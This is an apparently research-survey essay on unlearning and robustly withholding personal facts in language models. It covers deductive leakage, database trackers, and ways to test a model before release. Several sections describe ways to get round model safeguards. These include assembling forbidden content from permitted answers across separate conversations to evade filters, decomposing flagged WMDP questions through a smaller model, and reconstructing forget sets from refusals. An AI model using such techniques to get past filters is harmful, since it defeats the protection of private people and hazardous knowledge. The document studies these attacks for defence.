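Both studies found that a model can hide something when asked and still use or reveal it in another setting. This makes it more likely that a model trained to withhold Avery's date of birth would reveal it if asked when the designer of the Port Ellery footbridge was born, but neither study tested this. The user's gender and the hidden instruction don't belong to a named entity, so there is no name to replace with a description. In the guessing game, the model gives the description and the auditor has to find the word, which is the opposite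 of an indirect question.

The censorship study comes closer, because its instructions for generating questions encouraged indirect references and euphemisms and discouraged naming the topic. Some questions still use names, such as one about when Li Hongzhi, the founder of Falun Gong, left China. Casademunt and colleagues report results for the whole set, so the effect of the name is unknown. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, provides limited evidence from inside Qwen3 8B, where the same keyword produced a stronger or weaker signal of political sensitivity depending on the words around it. The model was evidently reacting to more than the keyword, but testing whether a description alone would trigger the censorship would require asking the same questions with and without the names.

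## Can a fact stay hidden when the facts around it remain?

A developer could remove Jordan Avery's date of birth from a model completely and still fail to hide it. Suppose the model retains the facts that the Port Ellery footbridge opened on 14 July 2023 and that it opened on Avery's 40th birthday. Anyone who extracts both facts can subtract 40 years to get the date of birth, 14 July 1983.

This is deduction, whereas most of the tests in earlier sections look for retrieval, in which the withheld fact is still in the weights and an indirect question brings it out. Better unlearning can stop retrieval, but a model trained from scratch on text that never states the date could still supply both facts about the footbridge. The person asking can then do the subtraction, so the model doesn't need to reason and none of its replies contains the date.

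### How few clues it takes

Suppose a developer wants a model to hide that Avery writes the "Old Girder" column. Readers know only that the columnist is one of 1,000 engineers in the region. The model reveals that the columnist studied abroad, keeps bees and once worked on railways. If the clues are independent and each fits one engineer in ten, they cut the 1,000 candidates to 100, then 10, then about one.

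Information theory measures identifying information in bits, each of which halves the number of candidates. Picking one engineer out of 1,000 takes $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits, and each clue that fits one engineer in ten supplies $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits.

Ten bits is often too little to identify one engineer. Avery fits all three clues, but each of the other 999 engineers has a one-in-1,000 chance of fitting them too, so Avery is the only match about 37% of the time. A fourth clue of the same kind raises that to about 90%. Overlapping clues narrow the search less. If most of the engineers who worked on railways also studied abroad, adding the clue about studying abroad rules out few of them.

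### Subtracting one permitted total from another

Database researchers faced this problem decades ago. A statistical database is meant to report averages and totals for groups without revealing facts about individuals. Denning and Schlorer warn in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* that even innocuous statistics contain traces of the data used to compute them, so someone who compares enough of them can infer facts about one person.

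An obvious protection is to refuse questions about very small groups. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) showed that users can almost always get round this rule with a tracker, a description of a larger group that lets them isolate the small one. Suppose a company called Meridian has 200 staff, and its salary database refuses to give totals for fewer than five people or more than 195. Avery is the only engineer who heads a division.

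| Question | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 40 | £2,400,000 |
| Engineers who do not head a division | 39 | £2,308,000 |
| Difference | 1 | £92,000 |

The database permits both questions, and neither contains Avery's name, but the difference is Avery's salary.

The larger group need not have anything to do with Avery. Let $C$ be the description that fits only Avery, $T$ any large group, such as staff who joined before 2015, and $q$ the total salary of a group. Then

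$$q(C) = q(C \text{ or } T) + q(C \text{ or not } T) - q(T) - q(\text{not } T).$$

The first two totals count Avery twice and everyone else once, and the last two count everybody once. Subtracting leaves Avery's salary.

The database fails because it checks each question separately. *Secure Databases* (1979) makes the same criticism of the access controls of its day, which had "no notion of a history of information already given out". Language models rarely give exact totals, so the tracker itself mainly threatens assistants connected to a company's records. But a chatbot that checks one reply at a time has the same weakness.

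### Removing everything that implies the fact

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, made deduction part of the definition of unlearning. In their example, a model should forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If it still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier, the forgotten fact follows. (Their rule ignores stepchildren, so in real families it would only make the conclusion likely.)

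Let $K$ be the facts the model knew before unlearning, $U$ the facts that the method removed and $L$ a set of logical rules. The deductive closure $\Omega(K \setminus U, L)$ contains the remaining facts and everything that follows from them under the rules. A method deeply unlearns a fact $k$ if

$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, L).$$

A developer would want to remove no more facts than necessary. Wu and colleagues call a set of facts minimal if removing all of it blocks the deduction but removing only part does not. There are often several such sets. In the example, the developer could remove the target fact along with either the fact of the marriage or the fact of who Wyatt's father is. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever set gives the highest share. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model kept.

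For their test, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, and wrote 48 rules about families. They fine-tuned four open models on these facts, then tried to remove 55 relationships, one at a time. This is how much else the two larger models kept once recall had reached 80%:

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 77% | 72% |
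| NPO | 69% | 74% |
| Task vector | 64% | 63% |
| Who's Harry Potter | 7% | 19% |

(The last method lowers the probability of words that a copy of the model, overtrained on the target fact, has come to favour.)

No method reached 80% on both measures in any of the four models. Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little other damage, but removing a single relationship deeply could mean removing more than ten facts. Most of the damage was to other family relationships. In the two Llama models, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the relationships.

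Even 80% recall is a lenient target. Recall below 100% means a method has removed only part of every minimal set, so some chain of deduction survives and the fact is still deducible by Wu and colleagues' own definition. Their random search for minimal sets could miss some, which would make measured recall slightly too low. The test also shows only that a deduction is possible, not how often a model, or a person questioning it, would make it.

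### When the surrounding facts only suggest the answer

Real facts seldom follow from one another with certainty. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, give the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at its summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. These two facts make it very likely that Mount Fuji is a volcano but don't prove it, because meteorites also form craters.

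The researchers chose 200 facts that each of two models could recall, from a large public knowledge base. After unlearning, they asked the model about related facts and kept those it gave with fairly high confidence. Based only on those facts, OpenAI's o4-mini rated how strongly they implied the target fact, from 0 to 5. On 50 test cases, its ratings correlated strongly with those of three PhD students. The effectiveness score is the average share of the original rating that unlearning removed, so 1 means complete success.

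In one case, a model had largely lost the fact that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it retained the facts that the firm was linked to Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge could infer the lost fact from these two, though a person would call that a good guess, because architects don't design everything their clients own.

In most settings, the effectiveness score fell by at least 20% once the judge could see related facts, and in more than half it fell by over 30%. These percentages are high partly because some methods had unlearned very little, so even a fall from 0.027 to 0.007 counts as 74%. In the 12 of 40 settings where the score for the target fact alone was at least 0.6, the fall ranged from 2% to 31%, with a median of 15%. In several of those 12, unlearning also badly damaged neighbouring facts, which accidentally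 removed clues to the target. Tests of the target fact alone therefore overstate unlearning, but when the unlearning has worked, they overstate it by less than the overall percentages suggest.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* gives a method for choosing which supporting facts to remove. The method treats facts as links between people, places and things, and looks for every chain of links that supports the target fact. It then picks the set of links with the lowest total weight that breaks every chain, known as a minimum cut. A link has more weight if the model is more confident of that fact.

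To find the chains, the researchers asked the model about each entity and also read related names from its hidden states. They tested the method on Harry Potter facts, choosing for each model the 100 with the most supporting chains. These are the results for NPO with retain training. The first figure in each cell is the score for breaking the chains, where 1 is best, and the second is the share of nearby answers that stayed the same:

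| Facts removed | Qwen3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Target facts only | 0.56, 95% | 0.39, 93% |
| Target facts and all supporting facts found | 0.95, 61% | 1.00, 20% |
| Target facts and the minimum cut | 0.88, 89% | 0.58, 84% |

On Qwen, the minimum cut got most of the benefit with modest side effects. On Gemma, removing every supporting fact broke nearly all the chains but changed four in five nearby answers. The minimum cut preserved most of those answers but left many chains usable.

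The method also did worse with more targets. On Qwen, the average score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 for 50 target facts to 0.73 for 200. The method can cut only the chains it finds, and it found none for 4% of the targets on Qwen and 7% on Gemma, although the books contained supporting chains for all of them.

### Hints in the training text and in the prompt

Removing a fact before training may not hide it, because the model can infer it from the remaining data as it learns. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports on five tasks in which the training data only implied a fact. In one task, after fine-tuning on distances between an unnamed city and known cities, the model could identify the unnamed city as Paris without writing out any reasoning. GPT-4 did better on these tasks than GPT-3.5.

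The city result seems compatible with Balesni and colleagues' finding that models could not combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning. In the city task, many training examples point to the same answer, so the model can gradually learn it. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) classes this as induction, or finding the pattern that training examples share.

Models sometimes inferred the hidden information from training even when they could not infer it from the same kind of examples in a prompt. So a developer can't show that a set of documents is safe by pasting samples into a chat and asking the model what they imply. But the tasks were artificial, and the data was designed to contain the hints. A private person such as Avery might appear in only a few documents, and nobody has shown that so few hints would be enough for a model to infer the hidden fact.

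Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) point out in *UnUnlearning* that a user can also bring back removed knowledge after training by putting it in the prompt. The model can then act as if it had never lost that knowledge. They conclude that even perfect unlearning cannot keep a model from using forbidden knowledge, so developers will also need to filter content.

Their argument is strongest for abilities. If someone explains a forgotten concept to a model, the model may work out consequences that the person couldn't. The argument matters less for a single fact, since a user who can type in Avery's date of birth already knows it. The more realistic danger is that the missing information comes from a source other than the user. For example, an assistant that searches the web might find a news report on the footbridge's opening and combine it with what it knows about Avery.

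### Why checking each answer is not enough

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) explain in general terms in *LLM Censorship* why a filter cannot stop a user from assembling a forbidden text out of permitted parts. The user can request each part in a separate conversation, where the filter has no access to the other parts or to the structure that joins them. This works even if the filter judges every reply correctly.

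Even a filter that permits only two replies, such as "yes" and "no", lets a user extract anything one bit at a time. Avery's date of birth is one of about 29,000 dates in an 80-year span, so 15 well-chosen yes-or-no questions would identify it. The first might be whether Avery was born before 1980.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this argument has conditions. A filter on the user's questions could block the yes-or-no method by refusing anything about Avery's age. The user must also know what to ask for and how to fit the parts together. Getting every letter of the alphabet from a model doesn't reveal a secret, because only someone who already knows the secret can put the letters in order. The second condition is easy to meet for a person's details, since anyone can subtract 40 from 2023 or compare three clues with a list of engineers.

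The 2023 argument also leaves out filters that use a model's internal representations. Such a filter might detect that a question about a beekeeping columnist concerns Avery, but it would still have to determine whether that clue, combined with the others, revealed too much.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, try to measure how much a set of harmless answers reveals. They compare the probability that the asker gives to the forbidden answer before and after the conversation, and define the leak as

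$$p_{\text{after}} \log_2 \frac{p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}.$$

In the Old Girder example, one clue raises the probability that Avery is the columnist from 0.001 to 0.01, a leak of 0.03 bits. Three clues that together rule out everyone else raise it to 1, a leak of 10 bits. Measuring each clue separately, for someone who starts with no clues, gives leaks that add up to only 0.1 bits.

Another test of the idea used multiple-choice questions from the WMDP benchmark that a filter had flagged as unsafe. A small model sent simpler questions to a larger one and combined the replies. With Mistral 7B as the small model, the average leak on biology questions was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a standard jailbreak, and the filter flagged fewer of the messages. The advantage on chemistry questions was smaller and may have been due to chance.

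Their theory gives a guarantee. Suppose that no single answer leaks more than $\varepsilon$ on average, whichever question the user asks. Then $k$ answers leak at most

$$k\varepsilon + \text{a term for how the answers depend on one another}.$$

Glukhov and colleagues say the second term can vanish when all the answers follow from a single truth. But the developer must set $\varepsilon$ for the best-informed asker. Someone who already has two clues about Old Girder gives Avery a probability of 0.1, so the third clue leaks 3.3 bits. The developer must set $\varepsilon$ to 3.3 for three answers to add up to the 10 bits that actually leak. A developer who considered only people with no clues would set $\varepsilon$ about a hundred times too low. In practice, nobody knows what every user has already learned elsewhere.

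The guarantee also makes the model less useful. The mechanism they propose gives the real answer with probability

$$t = \min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\text{worst-case leak of one answer}},\ 1\right)$$

and otherwise returns a blank. Suppose an answer can leak up to 3.3 bits, and the developer wants ten answers to leak no more than 0.33 bits in total. Each may then leak 0.033 bits, so the model answers only 1% of the time. An honest reader asking about the column's views on beekeeping gets a blank as often as someone trying to unmask the author.

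Glukhov and colleagues prove that any mechanism that meets the guarantee, not just random blanks, limits usefulness. Usefulness can stay high only if honest users want information that has little to do with the secret, or if the answers make someone seeking the secret more confident of a permitted conclusion.

The proof for their mechanism assumes that a blank reveals nothing, which is reasonable if blanks appear equally often on every question. But if they appear only on sensitive questions, a blank reveals that the question is sensitive.

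### When a refusal is the clue

Many unlearning methods teach a model to refuse questions about what it was made to forget. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) used these refusals to work out which questions a developer had made a model forget, without access to the weights or the original model (*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*).

Their program starts with questions the model was supposed to keep answering. It extracts the names and question patterns, tries different combinations, and concentrates on the names that draw unusual refusals. After choosing a name, it puts that name into every pattern and keeps the questions the model refuses.

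The researchers tried this on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three unlearning methods and three datasets of invented or test data, including TOFU. When a model had forgotten a single person or pair, the program identified the right one every time. It reconstructed an average of 86% to 95% of the forgotten questions, depending on the dataset.

The most striking case is NPO on PISTOL, a dataset about relations between pairs of entities. The unlearned model's replies shared no words with the forgotten answers, so the unlearning would have looked completely successful on an ordinary test. The program still reconstructed 96.1% of the forgotten questions.

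It also produced many false alarms in that case. Only 58.5% of its reconstructed questions were in the forget set, because the model also refused questions about related entities. A question counted as reconstructed if another model judged that it covered the same topic as a forgotten one, even in different words. LUNAR, an unlearning method that produces narrower refusals, led to fewer false alarms but still exposed 78% of the forgotten questions on average.

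The attacker needs many questions known to be outside the forget set, and the target must appear in some of them. On TOFU, the search took up to 5,000 queries, which a provider might notice, though stopping early halved that number. The method also relies on refusals that stand out in the text, so Au and colleagues expect it to do worse against unlearning methods that leave no such trace. It sometimes miscounted when a model had forgotten two entities instead of one.

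If the model gives the birthdays of other Meridian engineers but refuses to give Avery's, a user learns only that somebody wanted Avery's hidden, not the date. But a refusal can reveal the secret when the question itself contains it. Au and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant that has unlearned the link between a patient and HIV treatment, where an unusual refusal would confirm the link. Likewise, a user could ask whether each of the 1,000 engineers writes as Old Girder. If the model refuses only when asked about Avery and answers "no" or "I don't know" for the other 999, the user can infer that Avery is Old Girder.

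## What would robust withholding require?

A developer has withheld a fact robustly if no reasonable way of asking about the target entity reveals it more often than asking a model that never learned it. Take each family of questions $f$, such as aliases or descriptions. Let $L_f(M)$ be the model's leak rate on that family and $L_f(C)$ the rate for the never-trained control. The requirement is

$$\max_f\,\left[L_f(M) - L_f(C)\right] \le \delta,$$

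where $\delta$ is a small margin that the developer chooses in advance. The formula takes the maximum because someone who wants Jordan Avery's date of birth can use whichever route works. It subtracts the control's rate because nobody can stop a model from guessing. The model must also keep an agreed share of its other knowledge, or one that produces only gibberish would pass.

Anyone can alter an openly released model, so for such a model the comparison should also hold after the tester fine-tunes the model and the control in the same way.

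### Widening the forget set

Most unlearning methods train on a preselected list of examples, usually direct questions. In *Graph-Guided Selective Unlearning for Language Models*, Khan, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) look for other training examples that could bring back a forgotten fact. In their illustration, a model should forget that Acme Corp plans to buy BetaAI for $850 million, but another training example says that Acme's largest investment of the year is worth about $850 million.

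Their method, GraphSU, treats every training example as a point in a network. The link between two examples is stronger if they share an entity, a relation or an answer, if they mean similar things, or if training on them would change the model in similar ways. A relevance score then spreads outwards from the forget set:

$$r^{(k+1)} = (1-\rho)P^{\top} r^{(k)} + \rho s.$$

Here $r^{(k)}$ lists every example's score after $k$ steps, $s$ assigns the whole score to the original forget set, $P$ sets how each example shares its score among its neighbours, and $\rho$ is the fraction of the score that returns to the original forget set at each step. GraphSU adds the highest-scoring examples to the forget set, but trains the model less strongly to forget them than the original examples.

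Khan and colleagues compared this with the same training on the original forget set alone. These are the leak rates for fictitious authors from TOFU:

| Model and test | Original forget set | GraphSU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium, questions from templates | 93.25% | 46.83% |
| GPT-2 Medium, unseen free-form questions | 74.18% | 61.68% |
| GPT-2 Medium, the same free-form questions with the template test's scoring | 96.20% | 93.48% |
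| Llama 3.2 3B, questions from templates | 93.67% | 13.33% |

Most of the improvement disappeared on the 736 free-form questions, which another small model wrote without seeing the templates. These questions are a better guide to what real users would ask than the template questions are. The Llama result is more encouraging, but it comes from template questions.

The comparison also has a weak baseline. GPT-2 Medium leaked 91.25% on the template test before any unlearning, so training on the original forget set alone had achieved nothing by this measure. The free-form scores depend on how closely a reply resembles the right answer, so without a never-trained control it is unclear how much of the 61.68% is real leakage. The side effects were also large. In a version that used a small local model to extract facts from the training data, the score on questions about facts the model was meant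 to keep fell from 72.55% to 30.27%.

A longer forget set helps only if it matches what the model knows. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested this with 20 of TOFU's authors. For each author, the model knew five facts that the erasure request covered and five that it left out. Some requests also covered five facts that the model had never learned. After gradient ascent, the model gave these average probabilities to the right answers:

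| Facts | Before unlearning | Request covers known facts only | Request adds facts never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known and requested | 0.995 | 0.312 | 0.292 |
| Known but left out of the request | 0.996 | 0.624 | 0.382 |
| About other authors | 0.995 | 0.658 | 0.412 |

The model lost the omitted facts about as much as it lost facts about unrelated authors, so the loss was general damage rather than forgetting of the person. Adding facts that the model had never learned made that damage much worse. Someone who asks a company to erase their data can easily leave out facts the model has memorised and include facts it never learned, because they cannot see what it has memorised.

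Kim and colleagues therefore build the forget set from the model's own answers. In their method, CONFS, they prompt the model for facts about a person and follow up on the details. If an answer mentions a book, for example, they ask when it came out. They then drop claims that the model doesn't repeat consistently and turn the rest into questions. With gradient ascent, the overlap between the model's replies and the right answers fell from 97.9% to 37.4% for facts to forget, and from 98.1% to 84.7% for facts to keep. The results were weaker with NPO, at 48.8% for facts to forget and 62.0% for facts to keep.

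CONFS is still imprecise. In the TOFU test, 54% of its forget set concerned things the model had never learned, compared with 91% when the model was simply asked to recall facts. CONFS also starts from the person's name, so it could miss a fact that the model retrieves only from a description.

*From Anchors to Supervision* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a name, but its method, MAGE, writes reverse questions, such as which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014, and trains the model not to answer "Taylor Swift". With NPO, MAGE cut the score on RWKU's questions about the target person from 67.8% to 33.0%, and on the adversarial ones from 68.3% to 37.3%. But the model also lost knowledge that developers would want to keep. Its score fell from 69.0% to 40.4% on related people and works, and from 40.6% to 16.6% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test.

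*Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization* uses a gentler method, which rewards a model for replies that contain none of up to 50 terms linked to the target. The paper reports that the model kept 98% of its usefulness, but unlearning effectiveness was only 11%.

Standard benchmarks can also miss the damage. In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, Ko, Just and colleagues (2025) trained a program to search for harmless questions that a model could answer before unlearning but not afterwards. Up to 98.7% of the questions it found got replies with the lowest possible grade. That figure is a poor guide to everyday use, because the program was looking for failures. More worryingly, up to 75.2% of questions built simply from keywords in the forget set got the lowest grade too. A developer who has unlearned facts about Avery should therefore ask the model about other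 engineers, footbridges and newspaper columns.

### Making the removal last

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrivUn*, show how easily suppressed personal data can return. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on news articles and emails from the collapsed energy company Enron, then had it unlearn personal details such as email addresses. They asked for these details directly, and asked again after fine-tuning the model on just 50 examples:

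| Model | Direct questions | After fine-tuning | Score on news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.53% | 60.60% | 27.35 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.49% | 54.27% | 26.71 |
| NPO | 0.49% | 56.83% | 23.78 |
| RMU | 0.00% | 18.32% | 8.35 |
| Never trained on the details | 0.02% | 13.14% | 26.69 |

On direct questions, NPO looks almost as good as the control, but after the extra training it leaks 44 points more. Even the control reaches 13%, probably because company email addresses follow patterns that a model can learn from a few examples. RMU comes close to the control, but its score on news questions fell by about 70%.

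The fine-tuning also quadrupled the leak rate of the model that had unlearned nothing, so some of the increase comes from teaching a model to answer this kind of question. This suggests that direct questions can greatly understate what a model knows, even without unlearning.

Unlearning also suppressed email details outside the forget set by about the same amount. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that omitted facts survive. A likely explanation is that all the Enron questions used one template, so the unlearning suppressed a type of answer. Chen and colleagues found that a detail faded more if training on it would change the weights in the same way as training on the forget set (a correlation of 0.73 for gradient ascent). How well connected the detail's owner was in the email network made no difference. A developer who widens a forget set by following family or work ties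 could therefore miss some of the examples that matter.

Robust withholding requires more than making the model's replies match the control's. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate a control that had never been trained on the material to be removed, until their outputs were almost identical. When they then fine-tuned both models on that material, the imitator learned it much faster because its weights still contained knowledge that didn't appear in its replies.

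However, a new model with random weights, trained to imitate the same control, relearned about as slowly as the control itself. In this method, called distillation, the new model learns from the old model's outputs and does not copy whatever remains hidden in the old weights. Distillation also worked when the new model imitated an ordinary unlearned model.

Starting again from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tested a compromise. They damage the unlearned model's weights and then repair them by distillation:

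$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. A higher $\alpha$ makes the removal last longer but takes more computing power to repair. At its strongest, the method held up as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost. The developer had to label only 0.01% of the training data.

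Those results come from small models that were made to forget Korean, or multiplication and division. The method also slowed relearning of dangerous knowledge in the larger Gemma 2 2B, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a general-knowledge test. Lee and colleagues think the score was lower because they repaired the model with too little text.

This study did not test indirect questions about a person, and distillation alone would probably not prevent the leaks they expose. If the unlearned model still gives the birth date of the Port Ellery footbridge's designer, a new model trained to imitate it can learn the date from those replies. The developer has to widen the forget set before distilling. Even methods that target the entity itself leave some knowledge behind. Mahmood and colleagues, who developed ERUF, say they cannot claim complete deletion because they could still recover some knowledge.

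### Filtering the training data

The best evidence for lasting removal comes from models that were never trained on the material. *Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set. The filter that used a classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

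The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the removed subject, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within several hundred steps. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. But the models could still use the missing information when a prompt supplied it, as a web search might. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal handling of the subject blocked this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

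Filtering out a subject is easier than filtering out one fact about one person, because a subject has its own vocabulary. For a single fact, a developer could delete every sentence that contains both Avery's name and the date of birth. *Under the Influence* (2026) cites evidence that this only partly stops a model from learning a fact. In the paper's own experiment, the researchers also deleted sentences that mentioned just one of the two items, but only for entities found in fewer than 30,000 sentences. Doing the same for Avery would also remove the articles about the footbridge.

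Cutting smaller pieces of text limits that loss. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) finds that models can learn from short passages inside otherwise harmless documents. Catching them all by removing whole documents discards a lot of useful text, while filtering individual tokens can remove only the passages. The experiments removed medical knowledge while trying to preserve biology, so they don't show how well this works for a single date.

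The filter also has to cover every language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) describes removing facts from a model's Persian training text to test whether the model can still answer in Persian using what it learned in English. And filtering works only for requests that arrive before training.

### Working out who is meant

If the model still knows Avery's date of birth, the developer can add a filter that identifies the person before applying any rule. Such a filter would examine three things:

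- **The question.** It checks whether "the designer of the Port Ellery footbridge" fits anyone on a private list of protected people, using the whole conversation, since the user may have given a clue earlier.
- **The reasoning.** It looks for descriptions of Avery as well as the name, because newer models can reason without writing a name they have been told to avoid.
- **The answer.** It checks whether the reply states or implies 14 July 1983, for example by giving an exact age.

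The filter blocks a reply only if it concerns Avery and reveals the date. It allows replies about Avery's bridges or about other events on that day.

Checking the answer also helps with namesakes. In 2024, ChatGPT's filter stopped it from discussing anyone called David Mayer. A question about when Jordan Avery was born may not show which Jordan Avery the user means, but a filter that checks the answer can let "3 March 1990" through because that isn't the protected date.

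Requiring both conditions greatly reduces needless blocking. Suppose a service receives 10 million questions a day, and 100 of them seek Avery's date of birth. A filter that wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would block about 10,000 harmless questions a day. If the filter blocked a question only when two checks flagged it, and each check independently made errors at that same rate, it would wrongly block about ten. Real errors overlap, though. For example, both checks might wrongly flag a question about another Meridian engineer's birthday.

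*Deep Ignorance* notes that classifiers on a model's input can greatly reduce successful attacks but are unlikely to stop them all. To catch indirect questions, a filter has to be about as good as the model at working out who is meant, so a small filter would miss descriptions that a powerful model can resolve. MUNCH, which splits a question into direct ones before checking it, blocked most multi-hop leaks in tests but also refused more harmless questions.

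Like MUNCH, the filter has to keep a list of the facts that somebody wants erased. Its refusals can also be clues, unless the service declines to give any private person's date of birth. No filter of this kind prevents someone from deducing the date from facts the model is allowed to state.

### Keeping the fact outside the model

A company can keep Avery's date of birth in its personnel database instead of the assistant's weights, and ordinary software can check the user's permissions before fetching the record. If a colleague without access asks when the head of bridges was born, the software returns nothing. Rewording the question doesn't change this, because permission depends on the user's account and the record. However, the software must check the user's permissions rather than the assistant's.

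*Deep Ignorance* proposes a similar arrangement for knowledge that has both harmful and legitimate uses. Filtered models can use information from a prompt, so a provider could give them a database of sensitive material only when they are working for trusted users. The researchers did not test this.

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to all of pretraining, replacing the names of entities with anonymous labels so that a model would learn how language works but few facts about particular entities. The model then answers from evidence supplied with the question, with names replaced in the same way. The researchers trained on 2.5 to 20 billion tokens, far fewer than the 550 billion used for *Deep Ignorance*, so it is unclear how well this would work in a large model. Replacing names may also leave some facts attached to descriptions that contain no names.

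A separate store protects a fact only until the software puts it in a prompt. After that, the model may reveal it in another task, such as writing a birthday card. The developer also has to keep conversations containing the fact out of future training data. This approach can do little to protect facts about Stephen King's life, because they appear on so many of the web pages that models learn from.

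### How to test it

A tester who wants to know whether Avery's date of birth is safe could proceed as follows:

1. **Write several families of questions.** They should include direct questions, aliases, roles, descriptions, reverse questions and chains of two and three facts. The tester should also add other kinds of reasoning from the test by Qian and colleagues, such as elimination. Somebody who hasn't seen the training examples should write one more family, because GraphSU did so much worse on unfamiliar questions.
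2. **Check the questions.** Dahal and colleagues told the model that wrote their two-hop questions to make them unambiguous, keep them to 25 words and leave out the answer. The original model must also know the facts involved. Maharjan and Liu used a copy of Wikipedia from 1 January 2023, so that the models they tested were likely to have seen its contents. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* keeps a chain of facts only if the model knows every link.
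3. **Ask three models.** These are the original model, the one that should withhold the fact, and a never-trained control. If the developer filtered the training data, a fourth model is useful. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* includes a version trained with random sentences removed, which separates the effect of losing facts from the effect of losing text.
4. **Ask every question many times,** with the random variation that ordinary users would get.
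5. **Report the worst family.** If seven families leak 1% of the time and descriptions leak 41%, the average is only 6%. With many families, one may look bad by chance, so the tester should repeat the worst one with new questions.
6. **Measure what else the model has lost,** especially about people and subjects close to Avery.

Repetition matters because a low leak rate gives little protection against a persistent user. If each independent try has a 2% chance of revealing the date, the chance of at least one leak in 100 tries is

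$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

A test with no leaks doesn't prove that the rate is zero, either. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no leaks in 300 independent tries is $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.01.$$

The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 1%. But at a rate of 1%, a user who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of success. To show with the same confidence that such a user has at most a 5% chance, the tester needs about 5,840 tries without a leak.

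This much testing is practical for a small model. Khan and colleagues generated between 4,464 and 5,376 replies to check each erasure request, which took 63 to 83 minutes. At that speed, testing eight families with 5,840 tries each would take about 11 hours.

These calculations assume that the tries are independent. Asking one question 300 times shows how reliably the model withholds the date when asked that question, but little about how it responds to other descriptions, so the tester needs many different questions in each family. If the control model guesses some answers correctly, the tester should put a confidence interval around the difference between the two models' rates of correct answers instead of looking for zero leaks.

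### Hosted and openly released models

People who use a hosted model through a chat window can't change its weights or remove its filters. The developer can keep private records in a separate store, use unlearning or refusal training to make leaks rarer, and add a filter that identifies the person to catch most of the rest. If the model leaks on 2% of tries and the filter misses 10% of those leaks, the rate falls to 0.2%, and the chance of a leak in 100 tries falls from 87% to 18%. The true rate would probably be higher, because an unusual description may get past both the training and the filter. The service should therefore also limit repeated attempts, including those spread over several conversations.

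Hosting doesn't protect the weights completely. Chen and colleagues point out that some companies let customers fine-tune hosted models, which could bring suppressed details back. A developer who offers this needs to test the customised models and keep the filter running on them.

With an openly released model, anyone can remove the filter, so the weights themselves must not contain the facts. The best option is to leave the facts out of the training data. If the model has already learned them, the developer can unlearn a wide forget set, distil the result into a new model and release only that one. This costs less if the developer already planned to distil the model to make it cheaper to run. Before release, the tester should fine-tune both the new model and the control on a few dozen related examples, as Chen and colleagues did, and repeat the indirect questions.

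After release, the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. If Jordan Avery asks for erasure then, the developer can remove the date only from later versions.
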